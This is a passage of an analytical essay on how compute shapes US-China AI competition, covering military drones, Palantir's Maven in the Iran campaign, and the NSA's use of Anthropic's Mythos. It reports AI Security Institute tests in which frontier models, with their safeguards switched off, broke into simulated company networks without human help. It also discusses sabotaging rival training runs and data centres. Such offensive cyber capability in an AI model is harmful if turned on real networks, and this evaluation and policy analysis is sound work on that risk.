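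Coercion increased most clearly, since the controls are themselves coercive. They spread from machines to chips, memory and rentals as China found substitutes. The concessions on the H20 and H200 interrupted this trend without reversing it. Distillation may be the next target. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation and to treat cases as seriously as breaches of the chip controls. Just Security argues for government action on national security grounds, because copied abilities could reach Chinese military and intelligence systems. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, finds published Chinese research on such uses.

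Anthropic believes that closing the remaining loopholes in the chip rules and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 13 months if China could not use distillation is near the bottom of that range. A two-year lead would probably require a much larger compute advantage, about 170-fold instead of 16-fold if lead time grows with compute at the institute's rate.

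## How much computing armed forces use in practice

Export controls on China mainly target chips for large data centres, but much of the AI now used in war runs on far smaller computers. Some fit inside a drone. Others are servers that run a headquarters' planning software and need perhaps a few hundred data-centre chips. Frontier models in large data centres matter most in cyber operations, where the newest models can now do things that slightly older ones can't.

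### Computers carried on weapons

Pilots in Ukraine steer most attack drones by radio, and jamming often cuts the link just before impact. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot picks a target, and a small computer with a camera flies the last stretch. DroneXL (2026) describes a Ukrainian system that lets the pilot choose a target up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. The drone then finishes the attack without radio contact, but it doesn't search for targets itself.

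The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes vision modules for this purpose that cost about $70 each. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary figures from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent. The company claims two to four times as many hits for about 10 per cent more, but Defence Matters found no independent test data to support this. A drone with the module costs 18,500 hryvnias, or roughly $440, so one without it would cost about $400. At a hit rate of 20 per cent, each hit takes $2,000 worth of drones. If the module only doubled the hit rate, each hit would cost $1,100.

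Russia uses commercial hardware for similar work. Ukrainian investigators have found the Jetson Orin, a palm-sized Nvidia computer sold for robots and cameras, in several Russian weapons. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* lists one among the parts of a drone that navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported finding the same computer in a new Russian missile, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026).

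Russia may also have begun to let machines choose the final target. On 6 July 2026 a drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone had a camera and a Jetson Orin computer but no antenna, so nobody could have steered it. Ukrainian experts believe that an operator sent it towards the petrol station and that its software then chose an object to hit, such as a propane tank. The account depends heavily on Ukrainian officials, although the reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones. Ukraine has tested comparable systems in Crimea.

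One version of the Jetson Orin costs $249 and performs 67 trillion simple operations a second, according to TechSpot. By the same measure, an H100 is about 60 times as fast. A thousand drones carrying one Jetson Orin each have about as much computing power as 17 H100s. A million would match about 17,000 H100s, roughly an eighth of the 145,000 needed to train a model like Grok 4 in 100 days. Training the drones' recognition software takes more compute, but only a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a frontier model.

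This explains how Russia can put AI on its weapons despite having far too few chips for a frontier training run. Export controls also work less well against these computers than against data-centre chips, because ordinary manufacturers buy the computers for civilian products and a smuggler could carry enough for dozens of drones in a suitcase.

More advanced weapons may need more compute. Scharre told Rodriguez that the drones in Ukraine mostly don't cooperate with each other, and that 10,000 drones working together would be very different from 10,000 hunting separately. But a drone's weight and battery limit the computer it can carry, and an enemy may jam its connection to a larger one, so even a state with millions of H100s has to fit its drone software onto small chips. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, argues for this reason that forces in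 the field need different hardware from commercial data centres.

### Maven and the 13,000 targets

The best-documented use of AI at headquarters was in the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, planning software from Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven identified targets and suggested which unit should attack each one and with what weapon. The Pentagon had added Anthropic's model Claude to Maven in late 2024. Claude let commanders rank targets by importance and get a new list within minutes of a damage report. Officers were supposed to review every target before a strike.

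Reports on Maven often mention 13,000 targets, a figure from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, lists "13,000+" targets struck and does not mention AI. The White House repeated the total two days later. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a May speech that the campaign had used Maven for strikes across the whole battlefield, "13,000 targets in 38 days."

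The figure is therefore the campaign's total, about 340 targets a day, not the number that AI chose. Neither statement includes how many targets Maven proposed or how many of those officers rejected. The total also doesn't prove that such a campaign requires AI. By the US Air Force's count, aircraft struck nearly 20,000 aim points in about a month in Iraq in 2003, although one target can have several aim points.

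AI's clearest contribution was speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could do work in seconds that once took hours or days, but he didn't name any systems, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war.

The Pentagon has published how much its staff used Maven, but not how many chips this took. Use peaked at about 20 billion tokens in a day, which is what 80,000 heavy individual users of commercial AI might consume. On the assumptions used earlier for AI agents, each H100 handles about 500 tokens a second, so the busiest day needed about 460 H100s, or perhaps 1,500 to cover the busiest hours. Either figure is at most about 1 per cent of the chips in the Grok 4 example. The true number of chips could be several times higher or lower, because the model's size is unknown.

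Even so, Stanley said his biggest fear was not the enemy but whether the Pentagon could keep up with demand for compute. The United States has millions of suitable chips, so he was probably describing a shortage of secure capacity. Secret data can't go to an ordinary commercial server, and Stanley wanted more capacity at every level of classification.

More compute would not have prevented the campaign's most notorious error, which depended on old data and poor checking. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary finding that American intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base, and that people had not properly checked an AI-generated target list that included it. However, officials told the New York Times that human error was a likelier cause than new technology.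 Faster targeting makes old data and poor checking more dangerous because officers have less time to notice a mistake.

### The Chinese army and open-weight models

There is much less public evidence about the Chinese army's AI. In October 2025 Reuters reported a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, though a tender only shows what a unit wants to buy, which may differ from what it uses in the field. Reuters also found references to restricted Nvidia chips in tenders, patents and research papers, but couldn't establish whether the army had bought the chips before the export controls.

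Some uses are mundane. DeepSeek has become part of the Chinese army's effort to modernise military healthcare, according to an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cited in The Cipher Brief. Cheung examined other Chinese research on distillation for military use. None of this shows that the Chinese army has an equivalent of Maven.

Chip shortages would be a weak obstacle if China wanted a system like Maven. Maven's busiest day took an estimated 460 H100s, about one four-thousandth of the computing power that China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Export controls might still force China to run open-weight models on older or less convenient chips, but they could hardly keep AI out of its military headquarters.

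### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the best evidence that frontier compute can matter to a military. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over simulated company networks without human help. Its easier network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to attack and was used in the joint British and American test of July 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos was the first model to complete it. In December AISI published results for Zero Energy, a much harder network whose designers had not planted a route for an attacker to find.

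| Test, month in 2026 | Model | Successful attempts | Tokens or cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens, about $85 |
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
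| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not reported |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run | $429 (median) |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run | 73 million tokens, $168 (medians) |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the December ones from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours, which may be the time of the model's fastest run. AISI had spent five months building the network.

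These results exaggerate the danger to a well-defended organisation in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the simulated company had automatic protection but nobody watching for intruders. One important Windows defence was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not show a model could evade a capable security team. The Centre also pointed out that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI considers the results a minimum, since a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

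A single attack needs very little compute once the model exists. At $2 an hour for an H100, $168 pays for 84 chip-hours. But the attacker also needs access to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier the same year, failed every time. The barrier is therefore the cost of creating a frontier model or, for a state that can't create one, persuading an owner to allow such use.

Extra inference compute improves results too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across cyber and software tasks, the compute a model needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that would take a person an hour requires millions of tokens, and one that would take a week requires billions. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a state with the best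 model has more reason to buy chips to run it.

The gains diminish, however. In a different set of cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds five points, a state that uses 16 times as many tokens per attempt as its rival has a success rate only 20 points higher. It may do better to spread its compute over more targets.

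### What the NSA did with Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By June, the press was reporting that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using it for hacking, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. It was unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos in live operations, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report.

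Officials have said more about defence. An American official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). By August the NSA was also looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, relaying the New York Times, says tests were still under way to see whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign systems.

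The NSA kept testing Anthropic's Mythos even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A former official compared giving up Mythos entirely to "unilateral disarmament." The continued testing is a sign of intense competition, because the agency was willing to make an exception to its department's ban rather than risk falling behind. It doesn't show that Mythos has given the United States an advantage in any operation.

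### The argument that adoption is the constraint

Scharre is the best-known advocate of the view that armed forces are limited more by their ability to use AI than by their access to it. He cites a Bloomberg estimate, already a few years old when he spoke in October 2025, that AI accounts for about 1 per cent of the US defence budget, and concludes that AI is not a priority, despite what defence leaders say. He also estimates that the American military is five to ten years behind the frontier in using AI. If so, a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese companies "means nothing", because both armed forces will have had access to the same technology long before they learn to use it.

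The delay has little to do with chips. Scharre (2026) blames bureaucracy, slow procurement and military cultures that resist change. A former defence official told The Cipher Brief that most projects stall between the prototype and trusted use because they lack clean data, secure systems and clear authority. The US Army also struggles to keep the people who could help. An Army captain who trained in its programme for AI specialists writes in the Modern War Institute article that graduates are promoted less often than other officers. He thinks the decisive factor is how fast a force can turn an available model into a working system.

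The budget share is weaker evidence than the delay. One per cent of a roughly $850 billion budget is about $8.5 billion a year, more than the cost of the hardware for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The Pentagon also doesn't know exactly how much it spends on AI, and companies have paid for most of the models it uses. Even heavy use can be cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per token in the AISI test, Maven's busiest day would have cost about $46,000. Secure servers cost more, but a small share of the budget could still pay for a system that helps plan an air war.

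Maven only partly supports the argument about delay. The project began in 2017 with a small team sorting drone footage, nine years before the Iran campaign. Adding Claude to the existing system was much faster, since Anthropic released the first Claude model only in 2023. Within months of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and others. It now aims to put new commercial models into service within 30 days of their release, though it has no record of doing so yet. Much of the delay may therefore come from building the first system rather than from updating it. If so, a force that already has a system like Maven could benefit from a lead of several months.

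The delay is already short in cyber operations. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos about two months after Anthropic announced it. Its specialists already work on computers, so it doesn't have to retrain pilots or redesign vehicles. Scharre himself expects adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare. His argument that a short lead is worthless therefore applies much better to armies than to intelligence agencies.

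### Where a large stock of compute could decide the outcome

Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's view that in computer security, defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. This resembles a Tullock contest, in which only relative spending counts. The comparison is imperfect because a defender who repairs a flaw in widely used software protects every organisation that installs the repair, while an attacker may need only one flaw that everyone else has missed. Both sides still have a reason to buy compute, even if neither gains a lasting advantage.

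The figures below are rough estimates of the compute needed for different military uses. They are based on the same assumptions as for Maven, and on two billion tokens for a week of expert work.

| Military use | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Target recognition on 1,000 drones | 17 |
| Maven on its busiest day | 460 |
| 1,000 attacks like GPT-6.2 Astra's in one day | 1,700 |
| 10,000 week-long cyber tasks in one week | 66,000 |
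| One million week-long cyber tasks in one week | 6.6 million |

The last case is speculative. No government is known to have run AI agents on such a scale, and human staff might not be able to choose that many useful tasks or act on the results. Running the agents would take more than three times the chips China had at the end of 2025, but less than half of what the five largest American firms owned. A state with few chips could do the same work over years, but its targets might have repaired the flaws by then.

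The computing needed for frontier AI does not restrain competition in guided drones today. Russia and Ukraine both build these drones and use them in a full-scale war, guided by computers that cost less than a rifle. At headquarters, frontier computing matters mainly to a state that insists on the best model, since open-weight models need few chips and are good enough for much planning and analysis. Organisation and data are likely to matter more than computing there.

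The compute requirement has its strongest effect on attacks against well-defended networks, where it keeps the number of leading competitors small. Only states with access to the newest models can try the most difficult automated attacks, and only those with very large stocks of chips could run them by the million. But open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier in cyber tests by four to seven months, so an advantage over a particular defence may not last long. An agency that has found a flaw with a frontier model therefore has reason to exploit it before the target repairs it or a rival gets a model that can find it too.

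## What governments have done to gain, deny or limit compute

The United States and China have both tried hard to deny each other chips or the materials for making them. But companies have paid for most of the computing power, so there is little evidence of how much either government would spend on it. Most other states have settled for a share of someone else's technology. The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but there is no public sign that they have discussed limiting compute.

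### Company money and state money

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and four large Chinese companies to invest about $102 billion. The ratio of 7.5 to one is approximate, because the American total includes things like Amazon's warehouses, and the Chinese total leaves out Huawei and the state-owned telecoms companies, which also build data centres.

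| Money | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by large technology companies, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Largest recent state programme for chips | $52.7 billion (2022) | $47 billion (2024) | 1.1 |

The private investment figures exaggerate the gap further because, as Heffernan notes, they leave out China's guidance funds, through which the state invests in companies. The last row compares the American CHIPS Act with the third round of China's main chip fund. Both programmes run for years and support many kinds of chips besides those for AI. Chinese local governments add money of their own, so China's total public spending on chips may well be higher than America's.

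The contest model predicts that two rivals who value winning equally will spend equally, even if one pays more for each chip. If they value it differently, they will spend in proportion to what winning is worth to each. A spending ratio of 7.5 to one would then mean that winning is worth 7.5 times as much to the American side. That is quite plausible for the companies, since China's leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies on both sides seem to invest roughly in line with their markets. For the governments it is implausible, because nothing suggests that Beijing cares so much less about military AI. The state programmes are closer to the rivalry the model describes, and their spending is about equal, although one pair of figures can't confirm the prediction.

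Chinese companies would probably also spend more if they could buy more chips. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president expects the chip shortage to slow the training of its models, and that Alibaba's chief executive thinks his company's shortage could worsen over the next two years. Beijing contributes to the shortage by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H200.

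The $764 billion is about nine-tenths of the American defence budget. Congress did not have to raise taxes or cut other programmes to pay for it, as the British and German parliaments did for battleships. The American build-up therefore shows little about how a government would respond if it had to pay for the chips itself.

### What middle powers chose

In 2024 India's government approved a national AI mission worth 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, less than half of it for computing. The hardware for a training run the size of Grok 4's costs about four times as much as the whole mission. India uses the money mainly to give researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips, which is useful but does not make India a competitor at the frontier.

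The European Union chose to pool resources. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", four or five shared data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 145 days with H100s, or in about two months with chips 2.5 times as fast. Even with the faster chips, five sites would have a quarter of the computing power that Google owned at the end of 2025.

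The United Arab Emirates plans a campus much larger than anything India or the European Union is paying for, but the project depends on American companies and licences. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips and capped imports for most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rules that May, before the main obligations took effect.

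Relying on foreign models has also proved risky. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. The department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and the more widely used model returned abroad on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

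Woodward and Rogoyski consider building frontier models out of reach for nearly all states. The cheaper protections they recommend include open-weight models run on domestic chips, negotiated access, regional projects, and investment in skilled people and basic cyber security.

AI has also been compared with satellite navigation. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou. The comparison explains why even allies want alternatives, but it understates the cost of building one for AI. A navigation system does much the same job for decades, whereas a cluster that can train a leading model today may be far too small in two years.

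The cheaper protections also have gaps. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own chips is safe from an order like the June 2026 one, but it still has to buy the next generation of chips abroad. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China's government could restrict them, for instance after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Still, losing access to new chips or models would hurt gradually, because the state would keep the ones it already had.

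### Chip controls and rare earths

China has answered American chip controls by threatening the supply of raw materials. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A month later China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments then suspended these measures as part of a trade truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's control of rare earths therefore restrained American coercion more than the price of chips did.

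The rivalry has continued despite the truce. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule exempts American companies and is meant to keep Chinese firms from using the chips in those countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would expire later that month.

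Each government also has reasons to hold back. Trump reportedly postponed tougher limits on chips before the summit, telling reporters that it would be unwise to insult China just before he arrived. An analyst quoted by CNA thinks a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking machines would cross a red line for Beijing. If so, the two governments are bargaining over how far they may coerce each other, while neither gives up its ability to do so.

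### Taiwan

The United States and China both depend on factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62 per cent, while ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, puts its share of capacity for the most complex logic chips at 92 per cent. The figures probably differ because the sources define advanced chips differently and use data from different years. Insurance Journal also reports that industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion of world output. ITIF cites a US government working paper which estimates that a major disruption of the chip trade with Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips by 59 per cent.

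In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to model a Taiwan crisis and a break in trade. China's large electronics industry is a likely reason for the difference.

That estimate covers whole economies, and the balance in AI chips alone is different. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt chip production less in China than in Taiwan, although a blockade would make Chinese production harder too. Nvidia's chips come almost entirely from Taiwan, while most of Huawei's factories would presumably survive. A war could therefore nearly stop the growth of American computing power while China kept adding some.

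The United States would still start far ahead. Its five largest compute owners alone had about 14 million more H100-equivalents than China at the end of 2025. China would need about 16 years to make up the difference at Huawei's 2026 rate of production, but only about a year at the rate in Epoch AI's most optimistic case for 2030. A war would also end China's supply of Nvidia chips.

Analysts disagree about whether this dependence makes war less likely. Some argue that it protects Taiwan, because an attack would wreck industries on both sides. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a less interventionist American foreign policy, points out that China could not restart production after an invasion, because the United States and its allies control inputs that the factories need. American officials also have reason to fear an attack. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical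 Vulnerability*, based on an exercise with officials and industry representatives, found generally no good short-term responses to losing Taiwan's chips.

The same dependence gives the United States a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan. Chip controls may also weaken whatever protection Taiwan gets from its factories, because a war would not cost China access to chips it already cannot buy. Defense Priorities adds that efforts to deter China may convince Beijing that it is running out of time to act, much as some German leaders feared in 1913.

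Chips alone are unlikely to decide whether China attacks Taiwan, because Beijing claimed the island long before it made any. The damage to China's whole economy would probably deter an attack more than losing AI chips would. But that deterrent comes from shared dependence on a supplier, and it would weaken if China learned to do without Taiwanese chips.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the day after the American air campaign began. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and a drone landing nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* says Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a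 very large cloud provider.

Amazon divides its Emirati data centres into three groups so that one can fail without stopping the others, but the attack took two offline. Kahn (2026) reports outages in banking and payments. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and Amazon expected a prolonged recovery, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. The US military also uses Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Claude, but has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations.

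The attacks confirm that data centres are vulnerable. An Iranian long-range attack drone is commonly estimated to cost $20,000 to $50,000, about the same as one H100 installed by Amazon in Indiana. Air defences can raise the cost of a successful attack, but Amazon's customers in the Emirates could not rely on them.

There is much less evidence that anyone will start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. When Iran attacked Amazon's Gulf sites, it was already under attack and was hitting many other targets in the region. The sites ran ordinary business services, and there are no reports that anyone was training a frontier model there. Iran apparently aimed to hurt an American company and the states that host it. A pre-emptive strike on a Chinese or American training cluster would risk war with a nuclear power, so the attack on Amazon is a poor guide to whether either country would attempt one.

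### Counting chips for an agreement

Compute can limit competition directly when a state cannot afford chips or a rival refuses to supply them. It can also make a negotiated limit feasible, because chips are easier to count than software. A shortage takes effect without anyone's consent and usually gives the state that suffers it a reason to look for a way around it. A negotiated limit is possible only if both rivals want one, and being able to count chips does not make them want it.

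Sastry and colleagues argue for controlling AI through compute because compute can be detected, withheld and measured, and very few suppliers make it. The ability to measure compute and the small number of suppliers would help most in verifying an agreement.

If the United States and China agreed not to train any model above a certain size, inspectors could record the serial number of each AI chip at the factory and later check that it was still where its owner said. They could also compare the electricity use of declared data centres with the number of chips there. They would then have to check what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records.

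Inspectors could check a random sample of declared chips rather than all of them. If a state with two million chips secretly used 145,000 of them for a run the size of Grok 4's, a random check of about 60 chips would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of those used. With 20 million chips, inspectors would need to check about 630, which is still manageable if checking a chip reliably shows whether it was used in a forbidden run. No government has demonstrated such a check against a state trying to cheat.

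Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China alone amounts to enough chips to build nine clusters of the size in the example. Current estimates are precise enough for comparing two countries' total capacity but far too imprecise for enforcing a limit on individual training runs.

Denying chips to a rival can also make an agreement harder to verify. TSMC's records could cover nearly all of Nvidia's chips, but not those Huawei makes in China. As Washington withholds more chips, Beijing has more reason to build factories that only Chinese officials can inspect, and smugglers scatter more foreign chips among small buyers. Inspectors would then need access inside China. In return, American companies would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres without revealing their models or customers' data.

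A fixed limit would also loosen over time, and faster than the ship limits of 1922 did. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then after two years a limit on training runs would allow a model that would originally have needed 36 times the permitted compute. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or accept that it only slowed development. They would also have to decide what to do about inference, since a state that respected a limit on training could still run its existing models on millions of chips.

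Verification is still possible despite these problems. An agreement could begin with a modest requirement, such as notice of very large training runs, and become stricter as inspectors gained experience. But the supply of the best chips is unusually concentrated today, which makes verification easier, and that advantage will shrink if China's own production grows.

### The American–Chinese talks

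US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that the White House said it would meet by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence".

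Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention limits on chips, data centres or training runs.

The main new result from Shenzhen was a promise about military AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise goes further than one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, neither side gives up anything measurable by making it,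 and an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer really considered a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the summit that the details of the incident channel remained to be settled. The Straits Times reported pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump told other leaders at the same gathering that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. A China analyst told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely, because a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had exposed divisions in Washington and Chinese officials did not know whom to deal with.

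Chips were a major issue around the summit, but only as goods the United States could sell to China or withhold. Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's official summary of the meeting mentioned chips.

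The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs the main unresolved issue. A limit on compute would be difficult to add to their talks while Washington's policy is to stay ahead. Bessent told CNBC that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. The United States would have to give up part of that lead under an equal limit, and China would have to accept second place permanently under a limit that preserved it. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 in return for other concessions, but neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed a similar exchange for compute.

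## What simulations and expert forecasts add

No state is known to have attacked another's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead in AI, and no government has yet faced a rival with superintelligence. Analysts therefore rely on strategic arguments, computer models, role-playing games and expert opinion to judge what states would do in such situations. These methods can show what a prediction of restraint or war depends on.

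### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states will stop each other from dominating the world through AI. A state that thinks a rival is about to build superintelligence will fear for its survival and sabotage the project. It might start by secretly corrupting a training run and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. Each side knows this, so neither openly tries to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

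The argument depends on frontier training needing large data centres, which rivals can see and owners can't quickly replace. If a few hundred chips in an office basement were enough, a saboteur would not know where to look. On this account, the need for compute reduces haste because it leaves every leader exposed to sabotage. But this restraint comes from the threat of coercion, so competition may be no less intense overall.

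Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into steps, with China as the state that is behind. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These estimates are one analyst's guesses, and the result would be 15 per cent if each were ten points lower and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher.

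Critics doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that China has been only about six months behind, that AI may improve without a sudden jump, and that spies could steal a finished model. A state that expects to catch up within months has little reason to risk war. But Delaney notes that China might remain uncompetitive even with the same models because it has fewer chips to run them on. In that case, the shortage would give China more reason to consider sabotage.

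MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal has no clear red lines that states could monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop progress. The lack of clear red lines is probably the smaller problem. Delaney observes that Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would get an aircraft shot down, and this uncertainty makes Russia more careful.

The threat could also come from states that cannot train frontier models. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, since Russia has no other way to compete. Even if compute requirements leave only two states able to build the most advanced AI, several might be able to interfere with it.

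Owners can also make their data centres harder to attack. If deterrence by sabotage is the goal, Delaney advises favouring remote sites and stopping short of the strongest cyber security, so that rivals can see what is happening inside. Anyone who would rather see the United States win the race should want the opposite, including protected sites and training spread over many places. American companies already have commercial reasons to protect their secrets, so they are unlikely to accept weaker security for the sake of stability.

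### How long attacks on chips would delay AI

A 2026 quantitative model estimates how far destroying compute could hold back a determined state. Its author, whom Delaney mentored, chose milestones such as superintelligence and estimated how much compute each would take, allowing for better algorithms. The model takes growth in the world's chip supply from AI 2027's forecast and divides the chips among countries and sites partly using Epoch AI's data on large clusters. It uses a model from the AI Futures Project to link the number of chips to the rate of algorithmic progress. The author then removed chips from a country at a chosen date and measured how much later it reached each milestone.

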